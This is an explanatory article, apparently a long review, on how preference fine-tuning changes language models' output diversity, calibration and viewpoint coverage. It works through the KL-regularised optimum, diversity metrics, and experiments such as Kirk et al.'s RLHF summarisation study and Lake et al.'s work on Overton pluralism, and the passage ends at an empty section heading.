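# How preference fine-tuning changes the output diversity, calibration and creative range of language models

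## What preference fine-tuning does, and how diversity and calibration are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce an answer, a computer picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, which vary more when the model spreads probability more widely across tokens.

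To build an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, in a phase called *post-training*. Preference fine-tuning, or preference tuning, is the part of post-training in which the model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another.

Preference fine-tuning works well enough that nearly every commercial assistant has gone through it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, and human raters preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. But many researchers have since found that tuned models give more uniform answers to the same question, state their confidence less accurately and write less originally than their base models. Some of these findings reflect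 real losses, and others are largely due to how the researchers measured. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how the training changes a model's probabilities and what the usual measures count.

### The stages of training

A base model is trained to give high probability to the text of a very large corpus, which brings its distribution over texts as close as possible to that of the corpus (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). A good base model therefore reproduces the range of what people write, including errors and rambling. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of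 plant breeders. A post-trained version answers in two sentences and stops. Most measures of variety count the base model's drift as variety, which affects everything that follows.

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue next-token training on those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors. More recent recipes use a million examples or more, most of them generated by other models. SFT teaches the format of an answer. It can also narrow the range of a model's outputs before preference training begins, because a model that imitates examples from one or two sources picks up their habits.

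The next step in the original recipe is a *reward model*. Annotators see several answers to one prompt and rank them, and developers train a second network to give each answer a number, higher for the answers people preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties these numbers to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of zero means annotators split evenly, and a gap of 0.1 means 52.5% choose A.

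In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the SFT model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert stresses that SFT pushes the model towards the specific tokens in each example, while RLHF grades whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones.

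*Direct preference optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It replaces RLHF in many open training recipes.

The most recent addition is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which doesn't use human preferences. A program checks the model's answer to a math problem or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model only if the answer passes. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method and applied it last, after SFT and DPO. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept that order for their main models but also trained a set called RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model.

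This order is conventional, but developers sometimes depart from it. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 with a small round of SFT, a long run of RLVR, a larger second round of SFT, and a final stage that combined verifiable and preference rewards. According to Lambert, by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then training a single model to match them all.

The phrase "base versus aligned" is therefore imprecise. A study that compares a base model with the chat model of the same name measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages. Any difference could come from the SFT examples, the preference data, the verifiable rewards or the chat format, and researchers cannot tell which from the study alone. To isolate preference tuning, they need the model from just before that stage and the model from just after it. Few companies release both. Tülu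 3 and Olmo 3 are important here because their developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. However, even Olmo 3's base model was trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, because Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of base training to prepare it for post-training.

### The objective and its optimum

Reward alone makes a poor target. A model free to chase it would drift into whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, p(y) for the probability under the tuned model, and r(y) for the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

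average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The reference is normally the SFT model, so any narrowing that SFT caused is already in p₀.

This problem has an exact solution. In the short proof that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives, one differentiates the objective with respect to p(y), under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the result to zero. That leaves log p(y) equal to log p₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, or

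p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best possible tuned model is the reference model with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Physicists have long used the same form, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out, under the name of the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, and the first answer's reward is higher by 0.1. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.05 in its experiments. With that value, the first answer's probability relative to the second increases by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The first answer's probability therefore rises from 0.5 to 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88, and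 the second's falls to about 0.12.

Comparing scores on the objective shows why the optimum stops there. With the lower reward set to zero, leaving the model alone scores 0.050. Always giving the better answer gets the full reward of 0.100 minus a penalty of 0.035, for a score of 0.065. The 0.88 to 0.12 split scores 0.072, which is the maximum.

The size of the shift looks more striking next to the human judgements behind it. Under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.1 corresponds to annotators who choose the first answer 52.5% of the time, which is close to indifference. Tuning raises those odds to the power 1/β, here the twentieth power, and a faint majority taste turns into what the model does seven times out of eight. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work the same calculation with β at 0.001, which they describe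 as a common setting. The better answer then becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. (The values of β in different papers are hard to compare, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

So the method should produce some sharpening when it works correctly. A model that kept its 50–50 split would have learned nothing from the preference. The KL penalty limits the sharpening only to the degree that β allows, although in the original DPO paper Rafailov and colleagues describe it more hopefully, as "maintaining the generation diversity" and guarding against collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure.

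Preference fine-tuning can also make the output distribution more even. For example, if the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer answer has a reward advantage of 0.1, the same β of 0.05 changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. Whether tuning narrows or widens the distribution depends on which answers the reward favours, and it narrows more reliably if annotators tend to prefer text that was already typical.

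With verifiable rewards, all correct answers receive the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time, by a rare method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. With a small β, the wrong answers almost disappear and the two methods appear about 90% and 10% of the time. Total variety falls a lot, even though the two correct methods keep their 9-to-1 ratio.

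Real training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network can easily put all its probability on one correct answer, token by token, but has difficulty reproducing the full reference mix of correct answers, so training with a small β tends to concentrate the probability. Some developers also omit the penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did in its reinforcement-learning stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). With no penalty and equal rewards, every distribution over correct answers scores the same, so the objective does not favor keeping more than one of them.

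The KL term in this objective may not explain the loss of variety, although this is a popular explanation. Textbooks call the term "mode-seeking", meaning that a model fitted with it will settle on one peak of a many-peaked target and ignore the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for rigid distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, but not necessarily for flexible ones, which can match all the peaks. In their analysis, variety depends mostly on the strength of β and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities.

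DPO aims at the same optimum by a different road. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that is identical for all answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences of rewards, so that term cancels, and one can train p directly to make the observed preferences likely. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)) )

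where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In principle, then, DPO should sharpen just as RLHF does. In practice the two can differ, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs while RLHF keeps sampling from the model as it changes.

### Measuring variety

Researchers usually estimate diversity by sampling a small set of answers, often sixteen, and computing a score for the set. The four scores below are common, and the same set of answers can rate high on one and low on another.

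*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) measure lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A simpler measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, but this favours short texts, because longer ones repeat more common phrases such as "of the". EAD divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws, which is V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C) for C draws from V possibilities. Kirk and colleagues average the score over n-gram lengths from one to five. EAD counts different wordings as diverse even when they mean the same thing. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested on story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the tuned reasoning model, while a measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

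That second measure was *embedding distance*, the usual way to measure semantic diversity. A separate network such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Paraphrases therefore add little to the score. However, the score depends on what the embedding network learned to treat as similar. "The war ended in 1918" and "The war ended in 1919" probably get nearly identical vectors, although only one can be true. An off-topic answer raises the score because its vector is far from the rest.

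*Diversity by logical entailment* would detect the difference between the two dates. A classifier for natural language inference (NLI) labels pairs of sentences from different answers according to whether one follows from the other (entailment), contradicts it, or neither. More contradictions and fewer entailments mean a higher score. But two good stories about unrelated people neither entail nor contradict each other, so the measure captures little of the variety between them. And when answers to a contested political question do conflict, the score cannot distinguish a range of defensible views from incoherence, a limit that Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

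The *Vendi score* uses the similarities between answers to estimate how many distinct answers there effectively are. To compute it for n answers, one divides the table of pairwise similarities by n, finds the table's eigenvalues (which then sum to one) and takes the exponential of their entropy. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar. Sixteen answers that form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2. If fifteen are identical and one is completely different, the score is only 1.26, so a rare alternative raises it very little. Most studies compute the similarities from embeddings, so their Vendi scores miss any differences that embedding distance misses.

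None of the four metrics measures answer quality. Sixteen nonsensical outputs would score very well on most of them, so some researchers now measure effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs of sufficient quality. Others use the model's token probabilities, rather than finished texts, to estimate the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step.

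Any of these scores can measure two kinds of diversity, depending on which answers are scored together. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For *per-input diversity* they scored the 16 answers to one prompt and averaged over the prompts. For *across-input diversity* they took one answer from each prompt and scored the 500 together. A model that gives each question its own fitting answer, but repeats that answer every time the question is asked, has no per-input diversity and plenty of across-input diversity. If a model varies its content but opens every reply with the same phrase and uses the same headings, the repetition shows up mainly across inputs. Per-input diversity matters to someone who wants twenty ideas for a story, while across-input diversity is more relevant to the worry that millions of users will end up with prose in one style.

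### Temperature and calibration

Output diversity also depends on how the model's outputs are sampled. *Temperature* is a sampling setting T that raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values flatten the distribution. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. If the two answers from the earlier example were single tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, a temperature of 2 would change these to 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.5 would change them to 0.98 and 0.02. Raising the temperature is not a simple way to reverse the effect of tuning on diversity, because in a long answer it flattens the distribution at every step and makes unsuitable tokens more likely along with suitable ones.

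Studies sample at different temperatures. Kirk and colleagues used 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for all their models and cut off the least likely tokens, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. Using the same settings for every model is the fairer design, but it isn't neutral, because a low temperature also suppresses the unlikely tokens that give a base model much of its variety.

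*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Confidence may be measured as the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage it writes in its response, or the share of repeated samples that agree. Tuning can worsen calibration on one of these measures without affecting another.

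The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six of ten right at 60%, the gaps are 0.20 and 0. The bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.10.

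A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are uninformative. If the model had assigned 65% confidence to all twenty answers, its ECE would be zero, since thirteen of the twenty are right, but the scores wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be right. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score, and its value depends on the choice of bins.

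Under the formula for the optimum, a single shift in probability can affect both diversity and calibration. Suppose the two answers at 0.5 each are rival dates for an event, and the even split matches how often the model is right on such questions. If annotators slightly prefer the way the first answer reads, tuning raises its probability to 0.88 with no new evidence about the date. That shift both reduces variety and makes the model overconfident. If the reward had favoured the true date instead, the sharper distribution would have been an improvement.

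### What to ask of each experiment

1. *What did the researchers compare with what?* A gap between a base model and a finished assistant belongs to the whole of post-training. Only a comparison of the models just before and just after preference tuning can pin it on the preferences.
2. *Did they hold quality, length and sampling equal?* If the base model's extra variety consists of wrong answers, rambling or a higher temperature, its disappearance is no great loss.
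3. *Does the variety return under another prompt?* With finite rewards and a β above zero, the optimum gives every answer that was possible before tuning some probability afterwards, however small. An answer that no longer turns up in sixteen samples may be gone for practical purposes, or a differently worded request may be enough to bring it back.

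## Summaries from one model before and after RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, popularized the idea that preference tuning narrows a model's outputs. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, with davinci, the original base model. The term "mode collapse" comes from an older problem in GANs, generative models that sometimes learn to produce only a few kinds of output.

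When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words every time, even at temperature 1, that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, the new text fitted the edit for a while, then usually returned to the original ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the text became incoherent without first becoming usefully varied.

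The post's original title wrongly attributed the mode collapse to RLHF. Several sources later told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then pointed to OpenAI's index of its models, which describes the method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. So the best-known case of "RLHF mode collapse" came from an SFT model. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, and if some of those had been through RLHF, the SFT model may have learned their tendencies from those outputs.

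A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97 when janus asked it for a random integer, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were plainly more alike than text-davinci-002's, and that next-token probabilities could miss this. For example, a model might word each sentence of a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party.

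Outsiders could not use OpenAI's models to settle the argument, because they didn't know the training data and had no checkpoints from between the training stages. The same problem affects later work on these models. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, sampled 4,374 stories from three of them and found that successive versions were less able to write as different kinds of author, but the versions differ in more than one stage of training, so the decline can't be attributed to any single stage.

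### The experiment

Kirk and colleagues trained their own models, so any difference before and after RLHF can be attributed to the preference stage, which was not possible with the OpenAI models. They started from LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with short summaries to produce the SFT model. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post, then ran RLHF from the SFT model with β at 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the SFT and RLHF models at temperature 1.

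Per-input diversity falls sharply after RLHF on two of the three measures. In the paper's plots, the lexical score (EAD) drops from about 0.8 to 0.4, and embedding distance also falls by a large fraction. The entailment-based score changes by only a few thousandths. Diversity across inputs differs by only a few hundredths between the SFT and RLHF models on any measure.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older and weaker family of base models. Here they give exact figures, averaged over three ways of splitting the Reddit data. These are the scores for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

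| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Entailment-based (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The per-input lexical score of 0.07 is close to the lowest possible. If all sixteen summaries of an input were identical, each phrase would appear sixteen times, and the share of distinct phrases would be about 1/16, or 0.06. The tuned model therefore wrote nearly the same summary of an input every time, even at temperature 1. The entailment-based score also fell here, so its stability in LLaMA does not generalize. OPT may be an extreme case, since the two largest models were expensive to train and the researchers sometimes tried only one learning rate for them.

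The experiment gives strong evidence that RLHF makes repeated answers to one prompt less diverse, but only tentative evidence that it pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. Kirk and colleagues describe the small drop in across-input diversity in LLaMA as the first rigorous demonstration of this second effect. But in OPT, the gap in embedding distance is 0.10 for the smallest model and disappears at the largest size.

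It is also hard to call the per-input loss of variety a harm on this task. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RLHF summaries to the human reference more often than it preferred the SFT summaries to that reference, and someone who wants a post summarised rarely needs sixteen versions. The experiment shows that the distribution narrowed a great deal, but not how much of the lost variety was worth having.

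### Two controls

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model can't be the whole cause of the drop in diversity after RLHF, because it can improve summaries without making them more alike across posts. If the drop came only from the reward model scoring a certain kind of summary highly, any method that used it would produce that kind. They tested this with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the output. This uses the same reward model but leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. In LLaMA, the chosen summaries were about as diverse across inputs as ordinary SFT outputs, or more so, on the lexical and embedding measures. They also beat the RLHF model's summaries in GPT-4 evaluations.

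The control is not decisive, because it covers only across-input diversity, where the drop was small, and not the large per-input loss. Best-of-16 is also a weak form of optimisation. Picking the best of n samples can shift the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16, while the divergence in the RLHF run peaks at around 15 on the plotted training curve. Best-of-n selection with the reward model might also have narrowed the outputs if n had been large enough to produce a similar divergence.

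In the second control, Kirk and colleagues varied the KL penalty, training LLaMA with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. They expected a stronger penalty to reduce quality somewhat and preserve some diversity. As the penalty increased, quality generally fell, but so did per-input diversity.

The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1, a coefficient of 1.0 would move the probabilities only from 50/50 to about 52/48. A model that reached the optimum under a strong penalty would therefore have almost the same variety and win rate as the SFT model. The strongly penalised models had less variety than that, so training must not have reached the optimum. Kirk and colleagues give no theoretical explanation. One possibility is that the algorithm estimates the penalty from a limited number of sampled answers,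 and a large coefficient magnifies the noise in that estimate. The result doesn't refute the mathematics, but it gives developers evidence about how this kind of training behaves in practice, where raising the penalty did not restore variety.

### The starting point and the length of answers

Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of the SFT and RLHF models but not of the base model, so they cannot say how much variety SFT had already removed. Their experiment shows only that SFT models are more varied than the RLHF models made from them. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless cite it, in their slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, as evidence that the loss of diversity "does not occur for SFT models". Other studies have found losses during SFT. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, by Springer, Advani and colleagues, reports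 that SFT often reduces semantic diversity, and more so in larger models. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found one line of models that lost most of its semantic diversity during SFT.

The result also didn't carry over to general instructions. Kirk and colleagues ran initial tests on SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, also built on LLaMA 7B, and saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect this is because their diversity measures suit outputs of about a sentence, and answers to instructions are much longer. The training data could also explain it. The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which had already been through RLHF. If those answers were uniform, the SFT model would have had less variety for RLHF to reduce.

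Every study of this kind should account for length, because RLHF models tend to write longer answers and most diversity scores change with length. Suppose two answers draw facts at random from the same pool of ten. If each states one fact, they match one time in ten. If each states eight, they share at least six. The selection is equally random in both cases, but an embedding network will probably place the long answers much closer together. A tuned model can therefore look less diverse only because it writes more. If both models write long answers, the shared content can also hide a real difference between the models.

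EAD corrects only weakly for length. For 16 summaries of 40 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, random draws would give an expected 634 different tokens out of 640, so the correction changes almost nothing. For 16 answers of 400 tokens, the expected number is about 5,800 out of 6,400. Real English repeats tokens far more often than random draws would, so long answers still score lower than short ones. Length can also affect the entailment-based score. Kirk and colleagues computed it on sentences sampled from the outputs, and two sentences from long answers are more likely to be about different points, in which case neither entails nor contradicts the other.

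In summarisation, length may also explain part of the drop for LLaMA, since the researchers did not match the lengths of the summaries. It can't explain the OPT figures, because short summaries reach a lexical score of 0.07 only if they repeat each other almost word for word.

### Other comparisons by stage

The dispute over text-davinci-003 was about whether next-token probabilities are the right thing to measure. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a controlled series of models and, at each stage, separately measured how widely the model spreads probability over the next token and how much its finished outputs differ. SFT and the reward-based stage affected the two measures differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study traces the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward-based stage.

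*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures a similar split in the base, SFT and DPO versions of an open model called Zephyr. After DPO, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776, and the share of questions on which all the sampled answers fell into a single cluster rose from 0% to 4%. The paper calls this a collapse in response diversity, a strong term for a rate of 4%. Still, as in the wedding-party example, the answers to some questions lost all variety while the model kept two-thirds of its token-level uncertainty.

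*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the closest successor to the LLaMA experiment. It used the same sampling protocol with a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared several tuning methods, mainly to test how a model trained to summarise Reddit posts then summarises news articles. Embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.32 after ORPO, another method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. The drop from SFT to preference tuning therefore also appears with a better model and without a separate reward model.

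But the choice of SFT data mattered about as much. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, without preference tuning, gave a score of 0.31, slightly below the ORPO model's. Someone who compared only those two models could easily conclude that preference tuning has no effect on diversity.

The lowest scores came from synthetic preferences. The researchers had a larger "teacher" model summarise the news articles, then labelled its summary as preferred and the original one as rejected. Models trained on these pairs with DPO and similar methods scored only 0.07 to 0.08. Two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, kept more variety with the same synthetic data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25. The GRPO model beat the reference summary of a news article 80% of the time, against 79% for DPO, so the extra variety was not simply a result of learning less. The researchers suggest that learning from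 its own samples, with a KL penalty, keeps a model from settling on the teacher's templates. Learning from its own samples seems the more likely reason, given what the stronger penalties did to LLaMA.

The DPO model trained on synthetic pairs used the same template to summarise articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology. It opened with "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argues or describes. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of summaries from models trained on synthetic pairs, about the same share of the teacher's summaries, and 0.2% of summaries written by people. The automated judge did not penalise the pattern because it compared each summary separately with a reference, and each was fluent on its own.

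## Whether one longer answer contains what several base-model answers said

The summarisation experiments did not show how much of the lost variety was useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that for open-ended questions, very little of it was. In their account, a tuned model drops the base model's useless answers and combines the useful ones into a single longer answer. Five samples from the tuned model then look alike because each contains what the base model spread over five. The main experiments used an old model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but if the argument holds more widely, a fall in per-input diversity can leave the reader with more information.

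The two terms in the title come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). *Overton pluralism* means that a response presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. *Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does, so if 60% of people say yes, about 60% of its samples should too. Lake and colleagues use "distributional" more loosely, for any variety between samples as opposed to variety within one answer. They have no reference population, so they can't test whether models meet the stricter definition. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) does compare models with human behaviour, and finds that the base model matches it better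 than the post-trained one in almost every direct comparison.

### The coverage and stance tests

Lake and colleagues used 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history was. They drew five answers to each question at temperature 0.5. To measure self-similarity, they reduced each answer to its set of word stems, left out common words such as "the", and divided the number of stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Two answers with 30 stems each, 10 of them shared, score 10/50, or 0.20. These are the averages for the contested questions:

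| Model | Self-similarity | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, bare prompt | 0.17 | 37 |
| Llama 2 base, prompt with examples | 0.23 | 203 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 |
| Mistral base, bare prompt | 0.17 | 103 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.35 | 178 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 |

On the open-ended questions, self-similarity rose from 0.11 in the Llama 2 base model to 0.34 in the chat model, which is the familiar loss of variety. The answers also grew longer, from 149 words to 552.

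In the coverage test, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully a chat answer covered the information in the base answer it was paired with. GPT-4 also rated how helpful the base answer was, and the researchers computed the word overlap between the two answers. If tuning suppressed useful content, many base answers should be both helpful and poorly covered, but few were on the open-ended questions. The chat model tended to say the same things as the helpful base answers, and the base answers it covered poorly tended to be unhelpful.

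In the stance test, GPT-4 labelled each answer to a contested question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's stance also varied less across its five samples. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning shifted the model from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several views.

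They then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model using only a prompt, which included sample answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer to be imitated. On the contested questions, the closest of five base-model attempts had a similarity of 0.31 to the chat model's answer, while two of the chat model's own answers had an average similarity of 0.36. They take this as evidence that tuning brings out behaviour the base model already had. The comparison favours that conclusion because the summary supplies the answer's content and because the 0.31 is a best-of-five score set against an average. The average base-model attempt scored 0.25.

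### What these tests could miss

A long answer covers more than a short one, whatever the model chose to put in it. In the earlier example with a pool of ten facts, if a tuned answer states eight at random, it will include the one fact in a short base answer 80% of the time. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that tuning led the model to select the useful content, although the reader gets that content either way.

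Length can also distort the similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) re-examines an apparent difference in homogenisation between right-leaning and left-leaning Reddit users by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. The length pattern alone reproduced 81% of the difference.

Lake and colleagues ran no such control, but their averages allow a rough check. Giving the Llama 2 base model some examples made its answers more than five times as long but raised self-similarity only from 0.17 to 0.23. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest self-similarity, with answers of under 100 words. In the Mistral pair, self-similarity doubled while length rose by less than 75%. So length probably doesn't explain most of the increase. This is also a problem for the aggregation argument, since a 98-word answer has much less room to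 combine several others. The coverage and stance results come only from Llama 2, whose chat model wrote the longest answers.

Five samples are also too few to find rare views, so the test is informative about a base model's common answers but hardly at all about its minority ones. A view that appears in 5% of a base model's answers has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five samples. A temperature of 0.5 lowers that chance further. If the view depends on a single token with a probability of 0.05, against 0.95 for the alternative, this temperature reduces the token's probability to about 0.003 and the chance of seeing the view in five samples to just over 1%.

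A similar problem appears on tasks with checkable answers. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-trained models solve more tasks when given only a few attempts at each, but that larger base models often overtake them when given many. For the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training mostly added basic skills and expanded the range of tasks they could solve. Opinions differ from coding tasks and tool calls, but in both cases a small sample misses a base model's rare outputs.

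A subtler weakness of the helpfulness ratings is that GPT-4 rated each base answer as a whole, not the particular information that the chat answer left out. If a base answer contains one good point but is otherwise rambling, it gets a low rating, and leaving out the good point looks harmless.

The bare prompt made low ratings more likely. It contained only the label "Query", the question and the label "Answer", and the base model's replies to the contested questions averaged 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness. With instructions and three worked examples in the prompt, the same model averaged 4.00. Much of tuning's apparent quality control could therefore come from making up for a bad prompt. Lake and colleagues also ran the coverage test on the prompted base model and found that its better answers were better covered too. I would give that comparison more weight than the one with the bare prompt.

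An answer can include everything that five base-model samples said and still leave out most of the views on a list meant to represent what people think. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines coverage as the share of human-supported viewpoints that a model's output includes. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, using reference viewpoints that were machine-written and then reviewed by people. Three small tuned models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, averaged 17 to 20 out of 100 for coverage by default, and 21 to 27 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After the researchers trained two of the models with a reward for coverage, they scored 44 and 47. Some of that gain may come from learning the format of the references.

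The label "both" is also a crude measure of breadth. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between the share of viewpoints an answer covers and its political neutrality, so a balanced answer may cover few viewpoints. More coverage is not always better, either. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that a coverage score rises with every added perspective, even if the answer becomes harder to read. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, and one of the contested questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where a plain "no" serves the reader better than two sides.

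Lake and colleagues' evidence supports a modest version of their claim, that Llama 2 Chat mostly kept the common, useful content of the base model's answers. The evidence doesn't show what share of the lost variety was errors. Karouzos and colleagues later measured that share in the Olmo 3 models.

### Entropy over a whole answer

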